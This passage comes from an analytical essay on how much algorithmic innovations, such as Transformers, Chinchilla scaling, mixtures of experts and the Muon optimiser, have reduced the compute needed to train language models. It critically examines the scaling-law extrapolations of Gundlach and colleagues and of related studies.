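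Direct comparisons of LSTMs with full Transformers provide the evidence on the other side. In their 2020 study of scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as Transformers did. But the LSTMs stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the Transformers kept benefiting from earlier text through the whole passage. This may explain the steeper slope, because a better model has already learned the easy local patterns and more of its remaining improvement has to come from distant context, which an LSTM uses poorly.

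Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, measured compute exponents for LSTMs and Transformers on speech instead of text. At Amazon, they trained models on 23,000 hours of English voice commands to predict the next moments of speech. The exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, with the same irreducible loss for both. Halving the reducible loss would therefore take 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a Transformer. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol concluded that Transformers would eventually overtake them.

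Droppo and Elibol's exponents for speech also imply a saving that grows with compute, but by about 1.4× for each tenfold increase, compared with 1.9× for text in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. The crossing point differs too. If we extend the fitted lines for text backwards, the LSTM is better only below about 10¹³ FLOP, far too little to train a useful language model. Droppo and Elibol used one learning-rate schedule for all their models, so their study does less than that of Gundlach and colleagues to rule out tuning as the cause of the difference between designs.

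*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including ordinary Transformers, Performers (which use a form of attention that needs less compute) and MLP-Mixers (which use no attention), and found that the best design changed with scale. Savings that were the same at every scale could not produce this result. The paper is therefore good evidence that architecture can change how a model scales, but it doesn't support any particular estimate for the LSTM.

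*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with the xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM, and finds that the xLSTM reaches a lower loss for the same training compute. Its advantage grows with passage length, although the old LSTM was weakest on long passages. The flat slope in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments may therefore be specific to LSTMs as researchers built them before 2018, rather than common to all recurrent networks. The old LSTM is still the right reference algorithm for a history of progress, since it is what developers replaced. But the xLSTM result weakens the claim that attention was the only way to get the steeper slope.

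### A division into two kinds of innovation

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that some algorithmic advances depend on compute and others do not. They wanted to know whether restrictions on advanced chips would stop AI progress, since a developer with little hardware could still use advances that help at every scale. From published results, they classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and two changes to attention as compute-dependent. They classed layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention on a graphics chip, as compute-independent.

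They used translation results from the paper that introduced the Transformer to estimate that it reduces training compute by 20–50×. The upper figure compares one Transformer with an ensemble, a set of networks that produce a joint answer. The ensemble's compute includes training every member, so part of the 50× comes from training one network instead of several.

Sanderson and colleagues then tested the classification with small versions of GPT-2, one with about 50 million parameters and one with about 110 million. They trained each for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps a modified model needed to match the final loss of the unmodified one:

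| Change | Their class | Saving, 50M parameters | Saving, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

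(A value below 1 means that the change made training less efficient.)

The two changes to attention hurt the smaller model and had little effect on the larger one, as the hypothesis predicts. But the combined saving from the supposedly scale-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, these changes would provide no benefit in a model of any practical size, which is hard to believe given that nearly every developer uses them.

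The more likely explanation is that the models differed in their stage of training as well as their size. Fully training the larger model would take about 600,000 steps, so after 50,000 it was still at an early stage. A change that mainly speeds up early learning can look very different depending on when the experiment stops. With only two sizes, Sanderson and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from the effect of stopping early.

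Another problem is that the larger model's figures are inconsistent. With sparse attention it reached a loss of 3.42, well below the unmodified model's 3.54. It must then have matched the unmodified model before the last step, so by the paper's definition its saving should be above 1, not 0.96. The smaller model's 6% saving with FlashAttention gives an idea of the noise. It is presumably chance, because FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention and so cannot make a training step more effective.

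Together, the three independent changes saved slightly less than the product of their separate savings, which is 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the good combined result shows the changes reinforcing one another. The products are still much closer to the measured totals than those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment. Sanderson and colleagues added new components to an older design, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a newer one. This may explain some of the disagreement, because mismatched parts inflate the apparent gains only when an experiment starts from the newer design.

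### How far to trust the small runs

The largest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of what GPT-3 took. They defend this small scale by noting that many of the papers that introduced these innovations used models only slightly larger. They add that their exponent for the modern Transformer agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in 2024 with the same tokenizer and similar text. This agreement supports the Transformer exponent, but the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents also depends on the LSTM one, which has no comparable check because hardly anyone has published scaling laws for LSTMs trained on large collections of text.

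Very small language models also use an unusually large share of their parameters to represent tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 possible tokens, and the network stores a table with one row of numbers for each, where the length of a row is the network's width. In the largest LSTM, this table takes up about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 6% for the recurrent part. In the largest Transformer, the table takes up less than half. The table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the recurrent part grows with the square of the width, so a much larger LSTM would divide its compute between the two quite differently. This could make its slope steeper or shallower. Later researchers traced a similar problem, the error in the Kaplan rule, partly to small models and to leaving out the parameters in this table.

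The LSTMs had only one layer, whereas the Transformers became deeper as they grew. Gundlach and colleagues repeated the scaling runs with two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a flatter scaling slope. Droppo and Elibol prefer one layer for every 256 units of width, which also supports a single layer over most of the range. This is fairly good evidence for using one layer in models of this size, but it does not show what shape would be best for an LSTM with a billion parameters.

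Passages of 128 tokens probably make the Transformer's advantage look too small, because LSTMs fall behind mainly in the later part of a passage. Another setting puts the LSTM at a disadvantage. During training, its errors lead to corrections over only 32 tokens at a time, so it has little chance to learn connections across the whole passage. Gundlach and colleagues took this limit from a well-regarded 2017 LSTM recipe. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

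Tuning is the most serious difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate in each family, but took most of the LSTM's other settings from the 2017 recipe, which was tuned for a model of 10 million parameters and much smaller datasets. They did remove the recipe's dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it cannot memorise a small text. This lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted line, an improvement of that size takes about 8 times the compute, which is as much as the whole gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3.

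A setting that suits small LSTMs but becomes worse as they grow would make the LSTM's slope too shallow, whereas one that is equally bad at every size would only shift its line. Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, the LSTM would match the Transformer's slope if better settings lowered its loss by about 0.3 at the upper end and left it unchanged at the lower end. The dropout setting alone changed the loss by twice that amount.

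Gundlach and colleagues concede that an undiscovered set of good hyperparameters could narrow the gaps they measured, or even change the scaling relationship, as happened to some extent with SGD. They argue that a full search at every size would cost too much, and that the field needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well. If nobody found the settings LSTMs need to scale well while LSTMs were the standard design, the measured gap still fairly describes what developers gained by switching to Transformers. That gain would then come from Transformers being easier to tune, and not necessarily from their performing better when both designs are well tuned.

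The experiments barely test the third account of progress, better data, because Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on C4. Using a single dataset also limits what can be concluded from the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues found a compute exponent of 0.093 for Transformers, while the Chinchilla study, which used different text and a different tokenizer, found about 0.15. That difference is larger than the one between Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer and LSTM. How fast the saving grows depends on the ratio of the two designs' exponents, and no one has yet measured whether that ratio changes with the training text.

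## Extrapolating small experiments to a decade of gains

Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than a 100-fold saving at the scale of their own experiments. They measured 7.9× for the move from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, and took rough figures from the literature for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better datasets (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×). The product is 76×, and the 22,000× they set out to explain is about 290 times larger. They close most of that gap by extending their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 value on their compute trend for notable models.

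### The total and its versions

At that budget, they credit 352× to the switch from the LSTM to a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule, 3.7× to the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, and about 2.6× to everything else, for a total of 3,360×. The 2.6× appears to combine the 1.33× between the Retro and modern Transformers with the assumed 2× for mixtures of experts.

The two scale-dependent switches together save about 1,300×. On a log scale, that is 88% of the 3,360× and 72% of the full 22,000×.

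A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. The total leaves out datasets and tokenizers, and estimates for these from the literature multiply to 4.8×, which would explain most of the gap. But the 22,000× figure is so uncertain that a close match would not be strong evidence that the reconstruction is right.

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930×, and Gundlach and colleagues repeated that figure in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference. The revision of November 2026 halved it:

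| Quantity | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| LSTM to Kaplan-scaled Transformer, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 725× | 352× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Other innovations | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Scale-dependent share of the log gain | 89% | 88% |
| Unexplained part of 22,000× | 3.2× | 6.5× |

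The extrapolated gap fell by half between the versions, even though the measured gap in small runs rose. Gundlach and colleagues had tuned learning rates at more model sizes and raised the size of their largest LSTM from 11.2 million to 20.5 million parameters. These modest changes to the experiment moved the total by a factor of two, which shows how much it depends on the slopes.

### Two answers from the same lines

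The published fits let anyone redo the main step. With C in FLOP, the reducible loss (the loss above 1.9) is

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Retro Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Transformer would have a reducible loss of 0.81. Setting the LSTM's formula equal to 0.81 and solving for C gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the LSTM needs about 1,400 times as much compute.

If the LSTM uses the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, its reducible loss falls only to 1.31. The Transformer can match that loss with 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 230× less compute.

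Both answers are correct, but they describe different pairs of models. The first pair has a much lower loss, where the lines are further apart. The saving grows by a factor of 2.1 with each tenfold rise in the Transformer's budget and by a factor of 1.8 with each tenfold rise in the LSTM's.

Gundlach and colleagues evidently fixed the Transformer's budget, because 352 times 3.7 is about 1,300, and rounding in the published exponents can easily explain the difference from 1,400. This is the right choice for comparison with Ho and colleagues, whose 22,000× also measures how much more compute the old methods would need to match a recent model. However, it does not fit Gundlach and colleagues' own definition of f(C), where C is the old method's compute. Under that definition, the total at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would be about 600×, and the unexplained factor would be more than 35.

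The total also depends on the choice of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the frontier. Epoch AI points out that this figure comes from a trend through all notable models, and that the largest runs used far more compute. GPT-3 had used 24 times as much in 2020. At GPT-3's budget, the same two lines are about 4,000× apart, which would bring the total to roughly 10,000×. A researcher could therefore move the reconstruction closer to 22,000× or further from it by choosing a different frontier, without running any new experiment.

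### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

Gundlach and colleagues derive the multiplier for Chinchilla scaling without new training runs. They assume that the Chinchilla law correctly gives the loss for any number of parameters N and tokens D, then calculate how much compute a developer wastes by dividing the budget according to the Kaplan rule.

With the best division of compute, the Chinchilla law implies that reaching a reducible loss R (here the loss above 1.69) takes

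C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / R^6.51

A developer who follows the Kaplan rule chooses

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Putting these into the Chinchilla law gives that developer's reducible loss:

R_K = 28,738 / C^0.248 + 20.3 / C^0.0756

The first term comes from the limited size of the model and the second from the limited amount of text. The multiplier M(C) is the Kaplan developer's budget divided by the compute that would have been enough with the best division:

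M(C) = C × R_K^6.51 / (5.4 × 10¹⁹)

| Budget (FLOP) | Parameters under the Kaplan rule | Tokens under the Kaplan rule | Reducible loss | M(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 1.30 | 1.0× |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 0.54 | 3.4× |
| 10²⁵ | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 0.28 | 46× |

The Kaplan rule is almost exactly right at 10¹⁹ FLOP. With less compute, it makes models too small, and M rises again, to about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP. With more compute, it makes models too large for their data, and by 10²⁵ FLOP more than 90% of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of data.

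From there on, the Kaplan developer's loss falls roughly as C^(−0.076), half as steeply as that of a developer who divides the budget well, whose loss falls as C^(−0.154). The gain therefore approaches a power law, about C^0.51, even though both developers train the same kind of network. Gundlach and colleagues approximate the gain as 6.13 × 10⁻¹² × C^0.508 for budgets of around 10²³ FLOP, but at that budget their approximation gives only 3.0×, while the full formula gives 7.3×. The approximation becomes accurate only at much larger budgets.

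The last row of the table also describes a model that no developer would have built. Even GPT-3, which came out in the same year as the Kaplan paper, had only 175 billion parameters, while the rule calls for about 510 billion at its compute budget. Under the Chinchilla law, a run that balanced parameters and data well could have matched GPT-3 with a third of the compute, a 3× gain. The formula gives 11× because it assumes that the developer followed the Kaplan rule exactly. M(C) is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what developers gained in practice.

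However, an error in M would not change the total. Gundlach and colleagues trained their Transformers with plenty of data, so the 1,300× gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer already includes the benefit of Chinchilla scaling. They then divide by 3.7 to get the figure for a Kaplan-scaled Transformer. If the benefit of Chinchilla scaling was smaller than that, the benefit of the architecture was larger by the same factor.

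How the gain is split between the two steps also depends on which method's budget is held fixed. The 3.7× applies when a developer using Kaplan scaling has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. To match a Chinchilla-scaled run of that size, the same developer would need about seven times as much compute. If both steps fixed the newer method's budget, Chinchilla scaling would account for about 7× and the LSTM-to-Transformer switch for about 185×.

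### How far the lines have to stretch

The largest Transformer run used in the fits took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the target budget is almost five orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the degree of scale dependence might change with scale. It says in its newsletter that the runs were small because the project was short of compute.

The LSTM's line has to be extrapolated even further. To match the Transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the LSTM needs 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude more than Gundlach and colleagues used to train their largest LSTM. The 230× figure is safer in this respect because it extends the LSTM's line by five orders of magnitude and the Transformer's by less than three.

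At the largest LSTM budget tested, about 10¹⁷ FLOP, the lines for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer are 13× apart. On a log scale, that is a little over a third of the 1,300×. The rest depends on both lines staying straight at larger budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total would change if the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger. One version of the test gives a range of 485× to 35,860×, and another gives 17× to 2.16 million×. The two versions may differ in where the LSTM's line pivots when its slope is changed. A pivot near 10¹⁶ FLOP, in the middle of the measured runs, roughly reproduces the first range. Keeping the coefficient fixed at 39.7, which puts the pivot at 1 FLOP, roughly reproduces the second.

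The wider range is too pessimistic because the altered lines would miss the data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the fitted LSTM has a loss of 5.3. With the coefficient fixed, changing the gap by 25% would make that 4.5 or 6.2, and neither line would plausibly fit the training runs. The narrower range is more reasonable because it keeps the lines close to the measured losses, but it still covers a factor of 74.

An error of 25% in the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is quite possible, because it corresponds to a change of about 0.0065 in one exponent, well within the uncertainty about tuning and network shape. If the exponents for text had the same ratio as those for Droppo and Elibol's speech models, and the LSTM's line again pivoted near 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would drop to about 300×. Speech is a different task, so this is not a rival estimate, but it shows that a gap half as large would not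 be surprising.

The error could also go the other way. The calculation assumes that the LSTM and the Transformer have the same irreducible loss. If LSTMs cannot use distant text however large they are, their loss would level off at a higher value. The extrapolated Transformer has a total loss of 2.7, and an LSTM that levelled off above that could never match it.

A direct check would be to train a 2017-style LSTM with 10²⁰ FLOP or more. Nobody has published such a run, but the LSTM's modern relatives have been trained at that scale. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* reports 672 training runs with budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, a range that includes the reconstruction's 2023 budget. The xLSTM's advantage over dense Transformers held across the whole range.

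The second check stays closer to the original design. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained adapted LSTMs with 7 billion parameters, which predicted text about as well as Transformers of similar size. Instead of processing a passage one token at a time, they treated all the steps as one set of equations, guessed every answer at once, and corrected the guesses in parallel. Three rounds of correction were enough, and training steps ran up to 665 times faster than with a simple step-by-step program. They also simplified the connections inside the LSTM to reduce the computation needed for the corrections.

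Both networks differ from the LSTM of 2017. The xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with the kind of feed-forward blocks that Transformers use, and both projects benefited from years of experience training large models. Their results therefore do not refute the 1,300× figure, but they make it unlikely that recurrence itself makes a model a thousand times less efficient at this scale. Without the Transformer, researchers would probably have found some of these improvements to the LSTM, and the field would have lost less than the reconstruction implies.

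*ParaRNN* also illustrates how measuring in FLOP misses part of the Transformer's advantage. The parallel method performs extra arithmetic, so it looks less efficient in FLOP, yet it made these runs practical. Ho and colleagues had suggested that their own estimate for the Transformer might be too low for a related reason. A design that is easy to train in parallel lets developers use more compute, and the resulting improvement is counted in this kind of analysis as a gain from compute.

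### The choice of reference algorithm

Even with perfect fits, the rate of progress would depend on the reference algorithm, as it did for method Y in the toy example. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer design every year, on a budget that follows the historical trend. The developer's compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to dense Transformers.

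The 63% comes from the difference in slope. The budget grows about 4.1× a year, so the fitted exponents imply a gain that grows by 59% a year for the Retro Transformer and 73% for the modern Transformer. The 0% follows from assuming that a mixture of experts saves 2× at every scale.

With a Kaplan-scaled Transformer as the reference, the growth rate itself changes with the budget. The formula for M(C) gives the rates in the middle rows if the Kaplan developer's budget grows 4.1× a year:

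| Reference algorithm | Yearly growth in the measured gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM | about 63% |
| Kaplan-scaled Transformer, near 10²⁰ FLOP | 21% |
| Kaplan-scaled Transformer, near 10²² FLOP | 53% |
| Kaplan-scaled Transformer, near 10²⁵ FLOP | 85% |
| Dense Transformer | 0% |

Gundlach and colleagues stress that this goes further than the usual warning that a trend may not continue. In their example, the trend measured against LSTMs continues even though progress over current methods has already stopped.

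The LSTM is a natural reference for a history that begins in 2012, but using it makes old inventions look more valuable every year. One could instead value each innovation at the budgets of the year developers adopted it, much as statisticians update the basket of goods in a price index. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the Transformer at 77× for runs of 2017 size, and their formula gives about 2.5× for Chinchilla scaling at the trend budget for 2022. Multiplying these by 2.6× for everything else gives a rough total of 500×.

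The remaining factor of about 7, from 500× to 3,360×, comes from using the same inventions in larger runs, and is roughly a quarter of the total on a log scale. On this accounting, most of the reconstructed gain, including a very large jump in 2017, was available as soon as developers adopted the new methods. The gain still came from a few inventions rather than steady small improvements, but later growth in compute contributed less than the 88% figure might suggest.

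### Progress at a fixed budget

Another way to separate invention from scaling is to hold the compute budget constant, as Forethought does with the first version's results. Between 2017 and 2025, that version gives a total gain of 21,400× if budgets follow the historical trend, but 155× if they stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A factor of 155 is 7.3 doublings. Forethought spreads them over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, which gives a doubling time of 13 months, and compares this with the eight months that Ho and colleagues found. But the data Ho and colleagues used run from 2012 to 2023. Spread over those eleven years, the same 155× gives a doubling time of 18 months.

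The eleven-year version is better for comparison with Ho and colleagues, since the reference LSTM was available in 2012. (With the nine years that the 22,000× actually covers, the answer is 15 months.) Forethought's broader conclusion, that progress at a fixed budget was about half as fast, doesn't depend on this choice. In the first version, the trend-budget total for 2017–2025 is 14.4 doublings, about twice the fixed-budget total for the same years.

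The revised fits hardly change the fixed-budget figure of 155×. With the Transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the two lines are 62× apart, and multiplying by 2.6 gives about 160×. The revision did halve the gain at 2023 budgets, from 6,930× to 3,360×. The fixed-budget figure is therefore more robust than either of those, as we would expect from a budget only five times larger than that of the biggest Transformer run, although it still relies on extrapolating the LSTM fit.

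(Elsewhere in the first version, Gundlach and colleagues put progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP at only 20×, which is less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years. The two conventions for the budget may be the cause. If the LSTM has the 10¹⁸ FLOP, the revised lines are 22× apart.)

A doubling time describes this history poorly in any case, because most of the 155× comes from replacing the LSTM, which happened once. The remaining 2.6×, spread over eight years, is one doubling in almost six years. Adding the 4.8× from the literature for datasets and tokenizers would make it 12.5×, or a doubling about every 26 months. The pace of progress since the Transformer therefore depends mainly on the value of better data and on whether a mixture of experts saves the same 2× in a large run as in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues took both from other studies instead of measuring them.

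## Innovations since the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture of experts gives a 2× saving in compute at every compute budget, a figure they took from other researchers' experiments. Riquelme and colleagues had reported a saving of slightly less than 2× for image models in 2021. Muennighoff and colleagues reported a larger saving for language models in 2024, but not from a controlled comparison at equal compute. In their revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of scaling up the number of experts might help more in larger runs.

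### Mixtures of experts

Sparsity is the share of experts that are idle for each token. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and a router that picks 2 of them for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Then 3 of the 65 experts are active, so the activation ratio is 4.6% and the sparsity is 95.4%. Adding experts raises the sparsity.

Designers can also use more, smaller experts, which researchers call finer granularity. Choosing 2 experts from 64 allows 2,016 combinations. If the designer splits each expert in half, the router can choose 4 from 128 with the same amount of computation, which allows about 10.7 million combinations.

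In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, measured how the saving depends on sparsity and compute. They trained more than 300 models, with budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the main comparisons. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for dense and sparse models, then estimated how much compute a dense model would need to match each mixture of experts. Sparser models did better at every budget, down to the lowest activation ratio tested, 0.8%.

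For experts of about the best size, their fitted law works out as

saving = (A + 0.0163)^(1.025 − 0.0761 × log₁₀ C)

where A is the activation ratio and C is compute. (This takes the paper's logarithm of granularity to base 2, which reproduces both the best expert size and the saving that Tian and colleagues report.) The number in the first bracket is below 1 for a sparse model and the exponent is negative at these budgets, so the saving grows with compute.

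Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues had already found a much larger saving in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). They trained over 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law that includes granularity. According to this law, a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense Transformer trained with 20 times as much compute, and the saving passes 40× at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

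| Budget (FLOP) | Gundlach and colleagues (assumed) | Tian and colleagues, 3.1% of experts active | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2× | 2.9× | – |
| 10²⁰ | 2× | 4.6× | 20× |
| 10²² | 2× | 7.2× | about 26× |
| 10²⁴ | 2× | 12× | about 35× |

(The last two figures in the right-hand column assume steady growth between the two published ones.)

The two studies give different estimates of the saving from mixtures of experts, but in both it grows slowly with scale. With each tenfold increase in compute, the saving rises by about 26% under Tian and colleagues' law and by about 15% under Krajewski and colleagues'. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises by about 90% for the same increase in compute. Mixtures of experts are therefore scale-dependent, but much less so than the switch to the Transformer.

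Tian and colleagues tested their law with a larger pair of models. One was a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, about 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. The team trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much compute. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The mixture of experts had a slightly better benchmark average (45.5 against 44.0), but it did much worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

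This is good evidence that the saving grows. The sparse model used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 17 times the largest budget in the main comparisons. At that earlier budget, the law gives a saving of about 5× for a similar design. If the saving had stopped growing there, the dense model should have performed clearly better. But this is only one pair of runs, and on the Chinchilla curve a difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to almost a fifth of the compute.

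The 20× figure is probably too high. Tian and colleagues point out that Krajewski and colleagues used the same hyperparameters across their experiments and a sparser design than theirs, with 1 in 64 experts active rather than 1 in 32. The extra sparsity explains little of the gap, because halving the activation ratio in Tian and colleagues' law raises the saving at 10²⁰ FLOP only from 4.6× to 5.5×. A less well-tuned dense baseline could explain more.

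The extrapolation to 10²⁵ FLOP is also doubtful. Krajewski and colleagues fitted an irreducible loss of only 0.47, while other estimates for web text range from about 1.7 to 2.0. Their law predicts a loss of 1.37 for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla law. Differences in text and tokenizer make the comparison inexact but are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

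### Why earlier comparisons found less

Critics of the 2× figure object that many comparisons do not optimise each design separately. The simplest experiment trains a dense model and a mixture of experts on the same text with the same arithmetic per token. This is unfair to the mixture of experts because the two designs have different optimal sizes. According to the fits of Tian and colleagues, if both have a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the mixture of experts should use about 40% less arithmetic per token than the dense model and train on about 1.7 times as much text. Under the dense model's allocation, the mixture of experts is too large and undertrained.

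Training models of every size on the same amount of text can make an advantage that grows with scale appear to shrink. In 2022, Clark and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 130 billion tokens each and concluded that mixtures of experts lose their advantage over dense models beyond a certain size. Krajewski and colleagues explain this with their own scaling law. Mixtures of experts learn more slowly at first and benefit more from long training, so if the amount of text stays fixed while models grow, both designs become undertrained and the dense model eventually performs better. When Krajewski and colleagues chose the best model size and training length for each design, the advantage of mixtures of experts grew with scale.

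*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) supports the objection with experiments that vary size and sparsity together at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. More sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at every budget. One reading of its graphs is that activating 1 expert in 8 saves about 3× in compute and 1 in 32 about 6×, if the model trains on three or six times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively, as a dense one. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also finds that sparser models reach a lower loss at each of five budgets.

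These savings depend on having enough memory to store all the parameters the design calls for. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, dense models were best at most compute budgets when total parameters were limited to about 500 million or fewer, because a sparse model of that size has very few active parameters. A laboratory that tests small models under a memory limit could therefore reasonably conclude that mixtures of experts don't help.

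A constant saving is also theoretically possible. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents. Under those conditions, the saving would barely change with compute. The measured growth of 15–26% per tenfold increase in compute is close to that.

Forethought concludes from the two larger estimates that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the importance of scale-dependent innovations. Replacing their 2× estimate with 7.2× would raise the reconstructed total for 2023 from 3,360× to about 12,000×, which would explain most of the gap to 22,000×. However, fine-grained mixtures of experts only began to spread in 2024, so the replacement would credit 2023 developers with a later design. The 7.2× estimate is more relevant to progress since then.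 If budgets grow 4.1× a year and the law of Tian and colleagues holds, a developer who keeps using the same mixture of experts would appear to gain about 15% a year relative to dense Transformers, compared with 0% in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate.

### Optimisers

Most language models since GPT-3 have trained with AdamW. Muon, a rival introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of one parameter at a time. It averages recent gradients into a matrix that usually stretches some directions far more than others, then replaces that matrix with the nearest one that stretches all directions equally. Rare but useful directions then get as large a step as common ones. Calculating the new matrix exactly would take a lot of computation, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

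Papers often claim that a new optimiser halves training compute. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested these claims by tuning AdamW as carefully as ten rivals. They changed one hyperparameter at a time until nothing improved, and repeated this for several model sizes and training lengths. Tuning only the learning rate in the widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a new optimiser no better than tuned AdamW could show a 2× gain if the baseline used the original recipe.

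With AdamW properly tuned, no rival optimiser cut the number of training tokens needed by more than a factor of 1.4. The saving from Muon and other optimisers that work on whole matrices was largest in models of 130 million parameters. It fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion, where Muon no longer improved benchmark scores. These optimisers can also add up to 10% to the computation in each step, which could cancel almost all of a 1.1× saving in tokens. In an extrapolation to 7 billion parameters, Muon did slightly worse than AdamW.

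The saving shrank with model size but grew with the amount of text per parameter, so the effect of more compute depends on whether a developer uses it for larger models or for more text per parameter. At eight times the Chinchilla ratio, two other matrix-based optimisers, Soap and Kron, overtook Muon.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation for the shrinking gain. The best learning rate and weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights) change as a network gets wider and deeper, and the rules for adjusting them differ between optimisers. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for Muon and two similar methods and trained models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With these rules, all three methods saved close to 1.4× at every size. When they left the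 learning rate unadjusted for size, the saving quickly disappeared.

In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) also traced the shrinking gain to how weight decay controls the size of the weights. They fixed the size of each weight matrix and of each update, so that training changed only the matrix's direction. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon still saved about 10%, but this version saved 20–30%, and the saving grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way finished with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW model trained on the same 159 billion tokens. On the Chinchilla curve, that difference is equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as many tokens, which is surprisingly large next to the 20–30% saving. They chose the hyperparameters for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so part of the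 difference may come from tuning.

| Study | Model sizes | Saving over AdamW | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 130M–1.2B | 1.4× at most | Falls to about 1.1× |
| Qiu and colleagues, adjusted settings | 190M–1.4B | About 1.4× | Stays level |
| Qiu and colleagues, unadjusted settings | 190M–1.4B | Up to about 1.4× | Disappears |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, fixed-size weights | 1.2B | 1.2–1.3× | Not settled; grows with training length |

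Other studies also suggest that Muon's performance depends on the details of each version. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the original Muon did worse as models grew, while the variant D-Muon remained consistent. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that, to reach one target loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as a modified version of Muon.

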